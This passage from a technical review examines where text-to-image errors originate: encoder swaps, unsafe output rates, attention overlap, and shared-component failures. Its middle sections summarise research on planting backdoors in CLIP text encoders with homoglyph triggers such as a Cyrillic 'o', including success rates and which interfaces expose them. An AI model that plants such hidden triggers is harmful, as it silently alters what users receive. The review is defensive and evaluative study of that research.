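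Zeng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that this stage matters. They started with T5Gemma and a small adapter of 2.6 million parameters. Replacing the adapter with a transformer block of 17.2 million parameters raised the score for drawing long passages of legible text from 0.211 to 0.414. Keeping the small adapter and adding two more encoders raised the score only to 0.272.

In another experiment, two identical copies of the T5Gemma embeddings went through separate small adapters. The lettering score improved to 0.309, slightly more than with any single extra encoder tested. When both copies shared an adapter, the score was 0.225. Much of the benefit of a second encoder in these experiments therefore came from having more parameters to interpret the text.

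### How much unsafe output follows the data and how much the encoder

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) varied both the training data and the encoder. The researchers first held the encoder fixed and varied the share of unsafe training images, such as those showing violence or nudity. Each generator produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content, and an automatic classifier labelled the results.

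With about 8 million training images, unsafe output rose from 16.6% when none of the images were flagged to 20.6% when 1.2% were, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. The share of flagged images mattered more than their number, since the same 96,000 flagged images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 8 million and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. On harmless prompts, the rate stayed around 1% whatever the training data contained.

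Friedrich and colleagues then repeated the two lowest conditions with CLIP ViT-L/14 and with SafeCLIP, a version of it fine-tuned to weaken its representation of unsafe concepts.

| Encoder | Unsafe output, no flagged training images | Unsafe output, 1.2% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP ViT-L/14 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The last two rows allow a rough breakdown of the 18.5% rate of unsafe output that the generator produced with ordinary CLIP and unfiltered data. Filtering the data removes 3.8 percentage points with CLIP and 3.4 with SafeCLIP, an average of 3.6. Changing the encoder removes 5.5 points with unfiltered data and 5.1 with filtered data, an average of 5.3. So about 19% of the unsafe output is attributable to the flagged images and about 29% to the difference between the encoders. The remaining 52% persisted after both changes.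 The data would account for more if a larger share of the training images were unsafe.

Chance is a concern because Friedrich and colleagues trained each CLIP and SafeCLIP version only once. They retrained the T5-Gemma versions with five random seeds and generated images from each with five more seeds. With filtered data, T5-Gemma's unsafe rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% across seeds, so the gap between it and CLIP could easily be noise.

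The effect of the data is better supported. All 25 rates with filtered data were lower than all 25 with unfiltered data, which ranged from 20.6% to 22.9%. In the published figures, the results for the first training seed exactly match those for the first generation seed under both data conditions. One set is probably a copying error, but this does not affect the ranges. The gap between CLIP and SafeCLIP is also fairly convincing, since it appears with both datasets and all four classifiers tested.

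They go further and attribute the unsafe output that remains after filtering to the text encoder's pretraining. The experiment supports this only in part. More than half of the output in the division above remained with SafeCLIP, and it may have other sources. "No flagged images" means only that one classifier flagged none, and the other classifiers agreed with it on 62% to 70% of a sample of training images.

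Later training also affected how often the system produced unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the T5-Gemma generator on about 3,100 attractive images, none of them flagged as unsafe, and left the encoder unchanged. Unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the generator had become better at producing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones.

### Missing objects and the generator's attention

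An image generator given the prompt "a cat and a vase" sometimes draws only the vase. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade et al., 2024) attributes this to the generator's cross-attention. At each place in the image, the attention weights add up to one across the words of the prompt. If "cat" and "vase" both receive attention in the same region, the word with more weight leaves less for the other, whose object can then be missing from the image.

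The researchers ran 190 prompts of the form "a cat and a vase" through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and recorded the attention for each object. They compared three possible causes of missing objects: too little attention to an object, attention spread too widely, and overlap between the two objects' attention. Overlap correlated most strongly with missing objects.

They then reduced the overlap to see whether the missing objects would appear. During the first 25 of 50 steps, they adjusted the unfinished image $z_t$ by

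$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \alpha \nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of overlap. In the most successful version, $\mathcal{L} = -\lVert c_1 - c_2\rVert^2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the centres of the two objects' attention. The adjustment therefore pushes the centres apart. The encoder, the embeddings and the generator's weights all stay the same.

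On 1,275 new prompts, the average score from human raters rose from 57.5% to 80.8% when a partly drawn object earned half credit, and from 54.7% to 70.2% when it earned none. The score on an automatic test that required both objects rose much more, from 40.0% to 88.2%, but the human ratings are a better measure of the improvement.

This is strong evidence that CLIP's embeddings usually contain enough information to draw both objects. The generator often fails to use that information, but succeeds when it follows a different path. Other errors also declined. On Stable Diffusion 2, with 100 prompts per test, correct attributes rose from 59.75% to 73.75% and correct spatial relations from 56.33% to 63.66%. The average counting error fell from 2.74 objects to 2.09.

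Marioriyad and colleagues call overlap the root cause, but their experiment does not show what causes the overlap. If CLIP gives "cat" and "vase" similar vectors, the attention maps for the two words will tend to overlap. The vector for "vase" also carries some information about the earlier word "cat". A weakness in the encoder could therefore affect the image through overlap, and reducing the overlap would help whether or not the encoder causes it.

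The researchers partly concede this. They attribute an object's failure to get enough space to the random starting noise and to "the drawbacks of the CLIP text-encoder in representing complex prompts". Measuring overlap in generators that differ only in their encoder would show how much each factor contributes.

### Which errors follow the encoder

Errors in comparison, differentiation and negation are the most likely to come from the encoder. Comparison and differentiation improved far more than average when T5 replaced CLIP, and negation did when bge-Gemma2 replaced T5. However, reading more of Mistral's layers improved comparison and differentiation almost as much as replacing CLIP did, so those errors may come from the developer's choice of which vectors to use. Some of a generator's unsafe output also changes with the encoder.

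Whether a generator omits objects named in a simple prompt depends largely on how it handles the embeddings. Yue and Vance found the same for large numbers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Whether lettering is legible depends on the adapter and the training data. When Zeng and colleagues trained generators on one dataset at a time, lettering was poor with every dataset except one that specialised in images containing text.

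Wrong attributes, wrong spatial relations and errors with small numbers all became less common with a better encoder, but also when Marioriyad and colleagues adjusted only the unfinished image, so they do not have a single source. These experiments do not establish the source of errors involving reversed roles, differences in time or the contrast between "few" and "many", because none reports a separate score for them. GenAI-Bench's action prompts come closest to testing roles, but a proper test would pair each prompt with one that reverses the roles.

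## Experiments with defects planted in the encoder

Security researchers have run a more precise experiment than swapping whole encoders, usually for a different purpose. They train one specific error into a working encoder and put the encoder back into the system. They know what the error is and where it is, and they can compare the altered encoder with the original. If the error appears in the pictures only with the altered encoder, it came from that encoder.

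The planted error is usually a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual character. Researchers can therefore run the same prompt through the altered system with and without the trigger, which gives them a second control.

### The first test on an image generator

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, were the first to plant backdoors in the text encoder of a text-to-image system. They altered the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left the generator and decoder unchanged. One trigger was a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter but is a different character to the tokenizer. When a prompt contained it, the encoder produced nearly the same embedding as it did for an unrelated target prompt, in effect a deliberate erroneous agreement. A request for boats on a lake then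 produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley.

Ordinary prompts still worked. On 10,000 captions without the trigger, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated pictures differ from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 17.05 to 17.54. The backdoor probably did not cause this small loss in quality, because retraining the encoder without a backdoor gave 17.68.

Struppek and colleagues also varied how strongly they planted the backdoor. For each strength, they measured how close the triggered prompts came to the target prompt, both in the altered encoder's embeddings and in the finished pictures. They scored the pictures with a separate, unaltered CLIP model. The table gives averages over five altered encoders, each with its own target.

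| Encoder | Embedding similarity to target | Picture similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without a backdoor | 0.26 | 0.157 |
| Very weak backdoor | 0.35 | 0.190 |
| Weak backdoor | 0.71 | 0.280 |
| Moderate backdoor | 0.77 | 0.296 |
| Standard backdoor | 0.89 | 0.308 |

For comparison, pictures that the original system made directly from target prompts scored 0.303. Pictures made with the standard backdoor therefore matched the target about as well as if the user had asked for it.

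This is the most direct evidence so far that near-collisions matter as well as exact ones. At an average embedding similarity of only 0.71, picture similarity had already moved about 82% of the way from its value with no backdoor to its value with the standard one. Because 0.71 is an average, some prompts could have been almost at the target and others far from it. The values also can't be compared with the threshold of 0.88 that Tong and colleagues used for CLIP, because the two measurements probably use different vectors. In the original encoder, triggered prompts had a similarity of just 0.22 to their targets, well below the 0.70 to 0.90 found elsewhere for CLIP's pooled embeddings.

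Struppek and colleagues also used an encoder with 32 planted backdoors, without further changes, in a second system, a search engine for LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images. They searched for "A boat on a lake, oil painting" 32 times, changing only the trigger character, and got images close to the 32 targets. These examples don't measure a success rate, but they show the same defects affecting two systems that share little besides the encoder.

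The backdoors sometimes left elements of the original prompt visible in the generated image, and those meant to add an attribute could fail on people with a distinctive appearance, such as celebrities.

### The same defect through different interfaces

A generator relies on CLIP's text encoder, while other systems use the image encoder or the image-text score. Xiang and colleagues developed Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation (DIFE) to find out which systems a defect reaches. They froze the weights of six altered copies of CLIP and tested each through several interfaces. Five copies reproduce backdoors from earlier research. The researchers built the sixth, BadTextTower, by altering only the text encoder, so that "automobile" with a trigger acts like "airplane".

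For each combination, they first check whether the test makes sense. A text trigger cannot enter a classifier that takes only images, so they mark that case as not applicable instead of scoring it zero. The remaining results form an exposure matrix. A score of 1 means the backdoor always had its intended effect, except in the reranking column, which gives the change in how often the target ranked first.

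| Altered copy | Zero-shot classification | Classification with triggered text | Targeted retrieval | Image-text retrieval | Text reranking | Classifier on image features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | – | – | 0.0001 | – | 0.9996 |
| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.9994 | – | – | 0.0001 | – | 0.9992 |
| ContrastivePoisoning | 1.0000 | – | – | 0.0001 | – | 1.0000 |
| Bai-BadCLIP | 0.0973 | – | – | 0.0010 | – | 1.0000 |
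| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | – | – | 0.0009 | −0.025 | – |
| BadTextTower | – | 0.991 | 1.000 | – | 0.965 | – |

BadEncoder, Liang-BadCLIP and ContrastivePoisoning respond to a trigger in the image. They scored almost 1 when a new classifier used their image features, but 0.0001 in image-text retrieval. A developer who tested only retrieval would have found nothing wrong with them.

Xiang and colleagues' explanation, that the interfaces use different parts of CLIP, cannot fully account for this, because zero-shot classification also relies on the image-text score and all three copies scored almost 1 on it. In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares an image with a short text for each category and picks the best match. The retrieval scores are more likely low because a search that starts from ordinary text gives a trigger in an image little chance to act. A system inherits a backdoor only if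 it uses the altered output and the trigger can affect that output.

The matrix also provides no direct comparison between these three copies and BadTextTower, because they have no applicable interface in common. Branch swaps provide a better one. Xiang and colleagues combined the image encoder from one copy of CLIP with the text encoder from another, and ran the same test on all four combinations of original and altered encoders.

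| Altered copy | Both original | Only image encoder altered | Only text encoder altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| ContrastivePoisoning | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| BadTextTower | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.9910 | 0.9910 |

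For BadEncoder and the two similar copies, the backdoor is in the image encoder. Without the altered encoder, they scored about 0.1, which is what guessing would give on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For BadTextTower, the backdoor is in the text encoder, and a separate test of its image features alone gave a score of 0.0017. In each case, replacing the altered encoder with the original removed the effect.

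The other two copies are harder to interpret. ToxicTextCLIP comes from training on manipulated captions, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that poisoning the text did not give its text encoder lasting control over other systems. However, the backdoor was weak even in the test designed for it, where the target appeared among the top five results only 7.5% of the time, or 21.5% after tuning. The reranking test also left the trigger almost no room to raise the target's rank, because the target already came first in 98.5% of lists without the trigger.

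Bai-BadCLIP needs both a trigger in the image and a specially trained prompt. It scored 1.0 with both and about 0.1 with either alone. Its score of 1.0 in the last column of the matrix is therefore puzzling if that classifier used only image features. The test may have kept the special prompt, in which case the result does not show that the backdoor passes through image features alone.

BadTextTower also affected systems closer to real products. On COCO, the trigger raised the share of searches with a target as the top result by 52.5 percentage points. In another test, an unaltered generator produced groups of pictures and CLIP selected one from each. Using BadTextTower for the selection raised the share of target pictures chosen by 75.2 percentage points. A defect in CLIP can therefore change what a user receives even if the generator has no defect.

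Repeating the main classification tests with three random seeds barely changed the results, but the experiments cover only one size of CLIP, and most use CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues also did not alter a generator or connect one to BadTextTower's text encoder, so the Stable Diffusion results are better evidence about the step from text embedding to picture.

### One altered encoder among three

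Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets all its information about the prompt from one text encoder, so its generator has no other information with which to correct a wrong embedding. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders: CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 and T5-XXL. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) altered each encoder separately and tested all seven combinations that included at least one altered encoder. The trigger was again a Cyrillic "o". Depending on the test, it was meant to replace the whole picture, one object, the style or an action.

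| Intended change | Fewest altered encoders needed | Success with these | Success with all three altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 100% | 100% |
| Style | both CLIP-type encoders | 99.6% | 100% |
| Action | both CLIP-type encoders | 76% | 76% |
| Whole picture | all three | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The intact encoders weakened the defect's effect when it was meant to replace the whole picture. The success rate was 70% with both CLIP-type encoders altered and T5 intact, compared with 98% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the only text encoder was altered.

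Single objects had no such protection. If a prompt asked for a dog and the altered OpenCLIP encoder represented the word as "cat", the generator drew a cat, even though the other two encoders still represented a dog. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on FLUX in which altering T5 alone turned a dog into a cat. Which encoder has the most influence therefore depends on the generator and on what the error concerns, and adding more encoders will not always prevent a faulty one from changing the image.

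The 76% for actions probably has little to do with dilution, since altering T5 as well did not raise it. The generator may have trouble drawing the target actions, such as a person holding or kissing an animal. It would help to test how often the original system draws these actions correctly when a prompt asks for them directly.

All these rates come from automatic classifiers, and the tests for whole pictures and styles used only 50 captions. The evidence that ordinary prompts were unharmed also has a problem. Chen and colleagues report that pictures matched ordinary prompts about as well after the alterations as before, with a CLIP score of about 15 both times. But Struppek and colleagues measured almost the same value, 15.7 on this scale, for pictures and unrelated target texts, and about 30 for matching ones. Chen and colleagues' pictures may have been scored against the wrong captions,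 in which case the score could not have detected any harm. FID rose from 24.46 to at most 26.04, but it measures how realistic the pictures are, not whether they follow their prompts.

Backdoors planted by adding small modules, with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the three encoders combined, worked about as well as those planted by retraining whole encoders. An encoder's behaviour inside an existing generator can therefore change substantially even if the generator is not retrained, which is also relevant to repair.

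### Errors without the trigger

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked more closely at how a backdoor affects ordinary prompts. They used the method of Struppek and colleagues to plant a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that made pictures black and white when a trigger appeared. When they asked the altered system for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, it produced a colour picture, because the backdoor had damaged its ability to produce that style on request.

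To measure this semantic drift, they compared each prompt's embedding in the original encoder, $f_0(x)$, with its embedding in the altered one, $f_1(x)$:

$$\text{drift}(x) = 1 - \cos\left(f_0(x), f_1(x)\right).$$

They tested 120 prompts that combined 20 subjects with six phrases such as "grayscale photo", and 120 control prompts with neutral phrases such as "studio photo". None of the prompts contained the trigger. The average drift was 9.43 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the controls. For a backdoor that targeted blurry pictures the ratio was 3.17, and for one that targeted dogs it was 1.50.

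The drift also affected the pictures. With the black-and-white backdoor, the CLIP score between prompt and picture fell significantly more for related prompts than for controls, by up to 0.10 from a typical value of about 0.30. The 120 prompts provide less evidence than 120 independent prompts would, because they repeat the same subjects and near-synonyms.

For the dog backdoor, Chen and Zhu found no significant average effect on the pictures ($p = 0.83$). They argue that the backdoor still harmed the worst cases, but their figures hardly support this. The 5th percentile of changes in CLIP score was −0.026 for dog prompts and −0.023 for controls, and the 1st percentile was −0.0415 for dog prompts and −0.0423 for controls. The evidence for harm without a trigger is therefore good for one style but weak for objects.

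Earlier tests could easily have missed this damage because they averaged over general captions. If 1% of test prompts are for black-and-white pictures and the score on each falls by 0.10, the average falls by only 0.001. The small changes in overall quality that Struppek and colleagues reported therefore don't rule out serious errors close to the backdoor's target.

Chen and Zhu attribute the pattern to the encoder's use of the same weights for every prompt. In their account, training that moves triggered prompts towards the target also shifts the embeddings around it, even though the training is meant to keep ordinary prompts in place. In their measurements, neighbouring black-and-white prompts moved by unusually different amounts, mostly along a few common directions. When they planted a backdoor by training only the vector for one token, it had little effect on ordinary black-and-white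 prompts. This fits their explanation, because prompts without that token don't use its vector.

Drift also makes planted defects harder to use as evidence, because researchers may unknowingly introduce errors other than the one they intended to plant.

### How closely planted defects resemble accidental ones

When two prompts share an embedding, a finished generator is affected in the same way whether an attacker or CLIP's ordinary training caused the overlap. Experiments with planted defects therefore show that an error in the encoder alone is enough to cause errors in pictures, search results and selections.

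Experiments with planted defects are a poor guide to how often accidental defects spread from an encoder to the generative systems that use it. Researchers design backdoors to be strong and adjust them until they work, so success rates near 100% do not apply to CLIP's weaknesses with negation or quantity. A backdoor also needs a trigger that ordinary users rarely type, whereas people often use words such as "few" and "without".

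The researchers altered the encoder after Stable Diffusion's generator had learned from the original encoder's embeddings, so the generator had no chance to adapt. An accidental defect is present while the generator trains, so the generator can learn to use small differences between embeddings if they come up often enough. Planted near-collisions therefore probably cause more harm than accidental ones of the same size.

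A planted defect can also be harder for other encoders to correct than a natural one. The altered encoder in Stable Diffusion 3 represented a dog as a cat, which contradicted the other two encoders. An encoder that fails to distinguish "few" from "many" only omits the quantity, and T5 may be able to supply it without contradicting that encoder. The other encoders did not dilute the planted defect for single objects, but this does not show that T5 would fail to supply a missing quantity.

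Some accidental defects may resemble backdoors more closely. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a web notice, "this image is no longer available", that appears among the pictures in Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned internet images. The researchers suspected that CLIP models had learned the notice as a trigger. They searched for a matching visual pattern in their own model and in a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger collection of the same kind. When they added the recovered patterns to other photographs, the models gave the associated wrong answer 92.4% and 98.9% of the time, respectively.

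This is suggestive, but such a search can find patterns that fool a model even if nothing in the training data put them there. Running the same search for answers unrelated to the notice would show how unusual these rates are. The suspected trigger also acts through the image encoder, so a text-to-image generator that uses only the text encoder would not inherit it.

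## Statistical studies of inherited bias and shared errors

Researchers have looked for statistical patterns in models that nobody has tampered with to learn how often ordinary errors spread. Some measure a bias in a component and check whether it predicts bias in systems that use it. Others check whether systems that share a component fail on the same cases.

Evidence that generators inherit a bias from a shared component does not imply that they make errors on the same prompts, or the reverse. If CLIP associates nurses with women, every generator built on it might draw slightly too many female nurses, yet each could still make errors on different prompts.

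### Bias in CLIP's embeddings and in its search results

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied BLIP-2, a vision-language model from Salesforce, and two sizes of CLIP. The larger CLIP was ViT-L/14, whose text encoder is part of Stable Diffusion 1. They measured bias in each model's embeddings and in its image and text search results, then calculated how closely the two measures agreed.

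In one of their eight experiments, the bias concerned how pleasant or unpleasant a model's associations with a face were. For the embedding $w$ of a photograph, the measure was

$$d(w) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)}{\mathrm{sd}_{x \in A \cup B}\cos(w,x)}.$$

Here $A$ contains the embeddings of 25 sentences built around very pleasant words, such as "This is the word happy", and $B$ contains 25 built around very unpleasant ones. A positive score means the face is closer to the pleasant sentences.

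For the second measure, the model searched about 20,000 sentences for the 500 closest to the photograph. The researchers averaged human ratings of how pleasant the words in those sentences were. They repeated this for 1,000 images each of Asian, Black and White men and women, taken from a database of faces and from blends of faces within each group. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if both measures put the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

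The other experiments reversed the direction of the search or measured which social group a model associated with pleasant and unpleasant content.

| Experiment | Correlation, searching text with an image | Correlation, searching images with text |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: pleasant content retrieves pleasant content | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Baseline: a group retrieves the same group | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Bias: a group retrieves pleasant or unpleasant content | 0.81 | 0.78 |
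| Bias: pleasant or unpleasant content retrieves a group | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Counting each model and social group separately gives 114 correlations with an average of 0.83, of which 42 are for the baselines and 72 are for bias. The embeddings contained substantial bias. On a standardised scale, Black women scored −1.43, Black men −1.31, White women and White men about 0.45, and Asian women 1.21.

These correlations are high partly because CLIP's search ranking and $d(w)$ both use cosine similarities between the same embeddings. If a face is closer to pleasant sentences than to unpleasant ones, a search will tend to return pleasant sentences. The experiment also shows that a score based on 50 extreme sentences predicts the top 500 results from a much larger collection. Ghate and colleagues argue that the relationship is not trivial, because its strength varies between groups. With BLIP-2, the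 correlation ranged from 0.51 for Asian men to 0.86 for White women when the model searched for pleasant or unpleasant images.

One suggested explanation is that models represent some groups poorly because those groups appear less often in the training data, but the results are not consistent enough to establish this. White women had one of the highest correlations with BLIP-2 in one experiment, but their correlation was only 0.53 when the model searched for images of the same group, compared with 0.86 for Black women. The claim that larger models pass on more bias is also tentative, since it rests mainly on a comparison between two sizes of CLIP.

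A correlation within one group also cannot show that differences between groups carry over. If the words retrieved for every photograph of a Black woman were one point more pleasant, the order of the photographs and the correlation would stay the same.

The most important limitation in applying these findings to image generators is that this kind of search system ranks results directly from CLIP's embeddings, with no other network trained on top. Ghate and colleagues leave tests of image generation to future work.

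### Bias after further training

Evidence from language models gives much less support to the idea that bias in a component predicts bias in its uses. According to Ghate and colleagues, *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), by Steed and colleagues, found that reducing a language model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discriminatory results afterwards. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Steed and colleagues changed the component's bias and observed the effect downstream. Ghate and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Cabello and colleagues, in which bias in vision-language models did not consistently correlate with bias after fine-tuning.

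The two sets of results are compatible. Fine-tuning teaches a model new associations from the data for its new task, and these can outweigh the old ones. A direct search adds no new associations.

A text-to-image generator falls somewhere between these cases. Its encoder is usually frozen, as in the search experiments, so the original biases are still in the embeddings. But its developers also train a large network on captioned images, and that network can learn other biases from them. For example, if an encoder represents "a doctor" as equally close to men and women, but 80% of the doctors in the generator's training pictures are men, the generator will probably still draw mostly men. We therefore can't use the correlation of 0.83 in search or the weak effect after fine-tuning to estimate how much of a generator's bias comes from its encoder.

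The closest evidence is Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, in which a generator trained with SafeCLIP produced less unsafe output than one trained with CLIP. So changing an encoder's associations can affect a generator's output even when the generator learns from its own data. Repeating the experiment with encoders that differ only in a measured social bias would directly test whether generators inherit that bias.

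### Measuring whether systems fail together

Suppose a job applicant applies to ten employers and all ten use similar software to screen applications. If the software wrongly rejects her once, it may reject her everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization, and define a ratio to measure it:

$$H = \frac{\Pr[\text{all } k \text{ systems fail}]}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr[\text{system } i \text{ fails}]}.$$

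The ratio is the share of cases that every system gets wrong, divided by the share they would all get wrong if their errors were independent. A ratio of 1 means that the systems fail together as often as independent systems would, and a higher ratio means that they fail together more often.

If three systems each fail on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, all three fail together on $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of cases. If they fail on exactly the same cases, that figure is 10%, which is 100 times as high. Testing each system separately would not reveal the difference, because the individual failure rates are the same in both situations.

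The ratio depends on how many systems there are and how often they fail. Two identical systems with failure rates of 10% have a ratio of 10, not 100. If systems fail on most cases, the ratio cannot be large, because their failures overlap heavily even by chance. DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, for example, each failed about 70% of the time on Tong and colleagues' prompts, so their ratio must lie between about 0.8 and 1.4, however much their failures overlap.

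A high ratio also does not show that the systems share a component, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose 20% of prompts are hard, and three unrelated generators each fail independently on half of these and never on the rest. Each generator's failure rate is 10%, but all three fail on $0.2 \times 0.5^3$, or 2.5%, of prompts, which gives a ratio of 25. To find the effect of a shared encoder, a researcher has to compare the ratios for systems with and without one on the same prompts.

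### Systems trained on the same data

Bommasani and colleagues made such comparisons to test their "component-sharing hypothesis", the idea that systems with common components fail together more often. They ran separate experiments on shared training data and shared pretrained models, and got quite different results.

The data experiments used records about people. One dataset describes 1,000 German credit contracts, and the researchers trained one model to predict whether a loan was a good risk and another to predict whether the amount was above 2,000. On the other main dataset, which comes from the US census, they trained three separate models to predict whether a person was employed, had health insurance, or had an income above a threshold related to the poverty line. A person counted as a joint failure if every model was wrong about them.

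In the "fixed" condition, all the models learned from the same $n$ people. In the "disjoint" condition, each model learned from its own $n$ people, drawn from the same population. This definition of sharing is narrow because even the disjoint models learn from very similar data. The researchers tried four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged the results for each sample size over 25 runs.

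Models trained on data from the same people generally failed together more often than models trained on data from different people, although their individual error rates were almost identical. In some cases, especially in the census data, the models trained on different people had an equal or higher ratio of observed to expected joint failures. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this ratio can vary a lot by chance because few people are misclassified by every model.

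They also calculated the ratio for racial groups in the census data by replacing each person's failures with the average for their group. This ratio stayed close to 1 even where the ratio for individuals was clearly higher. Averages could easily hide shared failures in image generators too. Two systems might both fail on 40% of counting prompts, and only a prompt-by-prompt comparison would show whether they fail on the same ones.

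These results matter for shared encoders mainly because common training data can make separately built systems fail together, even without a common encoder.

### Systems built on the same pretrained model

To study shared models, Bommasani and colleagues first used CLIP's image encoder. They trained models to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models were small classifiers on top of CLIP's frozen features, some were fine-tuned versions of the whole encoder, and some had CLIP's architecture but started from random weights.

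The models trained from scratch had the highest ratio, followed by the frozen versions and then the fine-tuned ones. If sharing a pretrained model makes failures coincide, the frozen versions should have had the highest ratio and the models trained from scratch the lowest.

Bommasani and colleagues' explanation is that the models trained from scratch learned only from the celebrity photographs and picked up the quirks of that collection. CLIP had already learned from a much larger and more varied set of images, which may have protected the models built on it from the same quirks. If so, the comparison group also had a shared source of errors, because its models were trained entirely on the same data even though they had no pretrained component in common.

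A good pretrained encoder can prevent errors that separately trained systems would all have made, so sharing components does not necessarily make systems fail together more often. Whether a shared encoder increases joint failure overall depends on what developers would have used instead.

The second experiment compared three ways of adapting RoBERTa, a language model, to four tasks: classifying film reviews, news articles, questions and hate speech.

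| Adaptation method | Share of RoBERTa's weights left unchanged | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on frozen features | 100% | highest |
| Fine-tuning only the bias parameters | 99.92% | lower |
| Fine-tuning everything | 0% | about the same as fine-tuning only the biases |

Changing 0.08% of the weights had about the same effect as changing all of them, so the number of shared weights appears to be a poor predictor of how much behaviour two systems share. The experiment included no models trained from scratch, so it cannot show whether using RoBERTa raised the ratio. Because the four tasks used different texts, the researchers could only compare groups of texts associated with men and with women, and could not check whether the systems failed on the same text.

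In both experiments, freezing the shared model led to more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning it. This is relevant to text-to-image systems, whose developers usually freeze the encoder. However, the systems in these experiments added only a small classifier to the frozen features. An image generator adds a network with hundreds of millions of parameters or more, which has much more capacity to compensate for the encoder's weaknesses or to introduce its own errors.

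Later work sometimes overstates how much these results support the hypothesis. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), for example, cites them as support for the idea that adopting the same pretrained model makes systems exclude the same people. The experiments on shared data largely support the hypothesis, but the one direct comparison for shared models went against it.

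### How a more accurate algorithm can lower total welfare

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop lets one disease destroy the whole harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can be worse even in normal times, although the farming analogy suggests that it is better in normal times and worse when something unexpected happens.

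In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the errors in the firms' own rankings are independent. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

For example, this can go wrong with three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0 to any firm. Suppose each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and by 0.46 for the algorithm's. The firm's own ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, compared with 60% for the algorithm's. The table gives the average value of the person each firm hires.

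| | Firm 2 uses its own ranking | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its own ranking** | 6.21 each | Firm 1: 6.14, Firm 2: 6.38 |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | Firm 1: 6.38, Firm 2: 6.14 | 6.18 each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they get 6.18 each, less than the 6.21 each would have got if both had used their own rankings.

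A second opinion is valuable. If two firms share a ranking that wrongly puts the worst candidate in the top two, both follow it and one of them hires that person. With separate rankings, the second firm may notice the mistake.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its second candidate. This makes an independent ranking preferable to a copy of equal accuracy. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, because the competitor is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

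Suppose the algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as a firm's own ranking and slowly improves. At first, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers its own ranking, by the first condition. Once the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some point in between, it gets the same value from either choice. By the second condition, it would get more value if both firms used their own rankings. So both firms would be better off without the algorithm, even though a slight further improvement would make each of them choose it.

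The theorem proves that such a level of accuracy exists, but not that real algorithms are likely to operate at it. In the example above, the loss is about 0.5% and disappears if the algorithm improves a little more.

### Objections to the case against monoculture

Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the dangers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider three objections to monoculture: that it excludes people, affects how much control they have over their prospects, and wastes information.

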